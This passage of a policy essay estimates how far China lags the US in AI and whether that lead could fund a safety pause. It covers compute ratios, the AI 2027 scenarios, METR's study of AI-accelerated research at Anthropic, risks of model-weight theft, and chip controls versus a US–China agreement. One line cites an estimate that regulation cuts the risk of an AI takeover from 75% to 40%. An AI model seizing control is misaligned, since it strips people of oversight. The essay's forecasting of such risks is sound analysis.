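| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 2.5–5.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 5.5–8.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 10.5–13.5 months | 8.5 months |

The longest lag in the table is three times the shortest, but the cautious pause it allows is 17 times as long. So an error of one month, which hardly matters for most forecasts of the gap, can determine whether a pause is possible. With a four-month lag, doubling China's domestic chip supply would eliminate the cautious pause.

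American companies could use a seven-month lead to stop for seven months or to work at half speed for 14. If Chinese progress continued, either choice would delay their work by seven months and use up the lead. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when more capable AI can help with safety research and mistakes are more dangerous.

Ordinary safety rules would shrink the American lead much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete demands for safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means 2% of effective compute, the lead would shrink by about two days, assuming the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year. Even reserving a quarter of all compute for safety research, one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, would by itself shorten the lead by only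 about a month.

These calculations treat the United States as a single developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than either is to its Chinese rivals, so a company that paused alone could lose its position within weeks. US companies can use the national lead for safety only if the government or an agreement among them makes them all slow down. Even then, the pause helps only if they use the time well. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, good regulation that keeps the US ahead of China cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%.

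### China in the scenarios

China has a secondary role in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario has two endings, one in which the US slows down and one in which it keeps racing. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China stays three to six months behind the US in the scenario through 2028. China steals American research secrets and model weights but never fully closes the gap.

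This forecast has been fairly accurate so far, although part of the reasoning behind it has not. In the scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's AI compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. But Chinese compute has stayed divided among many companies. If China did concentrate it, the leading American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much, which implies a lag of one to two months with 50-fold growth, or two to four months with tenfold growth. A national project would therefore be a better reason to shorten the forecast lag than most news about chips.

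The AI Futures Project thought weak enforcement of export controls could reduce the American lead to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve it beyond 2035. Some forecasters think China could overtake the US soon after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography and American companies run short of electricity. But the group later used base rates to estimate that commercial Chinese EUV production would come in the late 2030s or the 2040s, so China is unlikely to master EUV in time. To overtake the US in the early 2030s, China would more likely need huge numbers of less advanced chips, access to foreign ones, or an American slowdown.

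AI might shorten the wait for EUV. The AI Futures Project suggests that better simulations could replace some physical experiments and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But AI that could cut many years from that work would probably be dangerous in other ways too. The first of the three dates would then have passed before the new machines made any chips.

How much Chinese chipmaking matters for AI risk therefore depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, Chinese lithography will have almost no effect on whether a Chinese company has one a year later. If it arrives in 2037, China will have had another decade to build factories and power plants. So people who expect slow AI progress have more reason to study Chinese chips than people who expect fast progress.

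Forecasters disagree about how capable AI will be by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) objects that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show that AI will soon surpass experts in every other field, where useful data may be harder to collect. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate later raised to about 75%.

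### Would AI-assisted research widen the gap?

When AI systems do research, the number a company can run depends on how many chips it has, and it also needs chips to test their ideas. Anthropic argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and then into a durable lead in AI.

The best evidence of a speedup comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal index and have gained about 29 since October 2025. The 95% interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times, but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about test difficulty. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's guess that AI caused most of the extra speed into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain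 the change, but its public report omits the evidence.

If Chinese companies get the same speedup once their models are equally good, the capability gap grows from nine points to 17, but the lag and the time available for a pause both stay at seven months.

The lag in time grows only if Chinese companies get a smaller speedup when they reach the same stage, which is plausible because they have fewer chips. If American progress becomes twice as fast and Chinese progress later becomes only 1.5 times as fast, the lag grows by a quarter of a month every month, or three months a year. AI-assisted research would therefore create a large gap in capability while the lag was still fairly short.

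A much stronger speedup would make even a short lag decisive. The AI Futures Project modeled a research staff 1,000 times larger, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers. In that model, progress became only 25 times as fast, because experiments still needed compute. At that speed, seven months would bring as much progress as almost 15 years at the old pace.

Tadepalli thinks more compute for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's speedup. If so, AI is doing less of the research than METR guessed, but Chinese developers would find the speedup harder to match because they are short of compute.

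Several things could stop the gap from growing. Research secrets spread through papers, conversations with released models, and employees who change jobs, so the AI Futures Project expected the big companies in both countries to stay within about a year of each other. Distillation also helps Chinese companies keep up, but only if they can use the model. If a company kept its best model for AI research internal, others couldn't distill it, and stealing it would become more attractive.

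Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps its weights. Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that in July a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Copying the weights would be harder than that break-in because a large model fills terabytes and a company can limit how fast data leaves its servers, but a recipe is much smaller.

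A successful theft of the weights would reduce China's lag to almost nothing that day, however few chips China had. After that, China's chip supply would limit how many copies of the stolen AI researcher it could run, and in the example above the lag would grow again by three months a year. A forecast that extrapolates from past lags into a period of automated research should therefore include a separate probability of theft.

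### Tighter controls or an agreement?

People who agree that a short lead is dangerous disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants the US to enforce chip controls more strictly and stop distillation. It says these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race discourages companies and governments from taking precautions, and that China would be more willing to discuss safety if the US were far ahead. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

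Anthropic's projected US lead looks optimistic. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the US 11 times China's compute. If losing distillation also made Chinese compute a third as effective, the US would have 33 times China's effective compute. China would then lag by about 11 months if the frontier's effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or 18 months if it grows tenfold. For the lead to fall within Anthropic's range, progress would have to be slower than the best current estimates, or China would need some further disadvantage, such as a smaller speedup from AI.

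The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement with China because a pause by the US alone could last at most about a year, while an agreement could provide years or even decades. Its plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until it is safe to continue.

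It is unclear whether China would agree. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. If he is right, a larger American lead gives the US more bargaining power but also makes a freeze at current levels less acceptable to China.

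Chinese officials take some of the same risks seriously. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival, although it didn't call for slowing down. Four days later, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Meanwhile, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building AI with general human-level abilities. That might make policymakers less committed to racing, but Chinese companies could still race on their own.

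Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both extending the American lead, to buy time and bargaining power, and keeping cooperation possible. In the underlying report, IFP proposes that the American and Chinese governments jointly develop guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

Some errors about Chinese chips would matter much more if inspectors had to verify an agreement limiting AI training, because they would have to account for hidden chips, including smuggled ones. If they missed 1% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that China could use at the end of 2025, those 28,000 would be enough to pre-train a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro in about ten days. The 90% range for China's total is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so inspectors would need a far more accurate count than forecasters need to estimate China's lag in AI.
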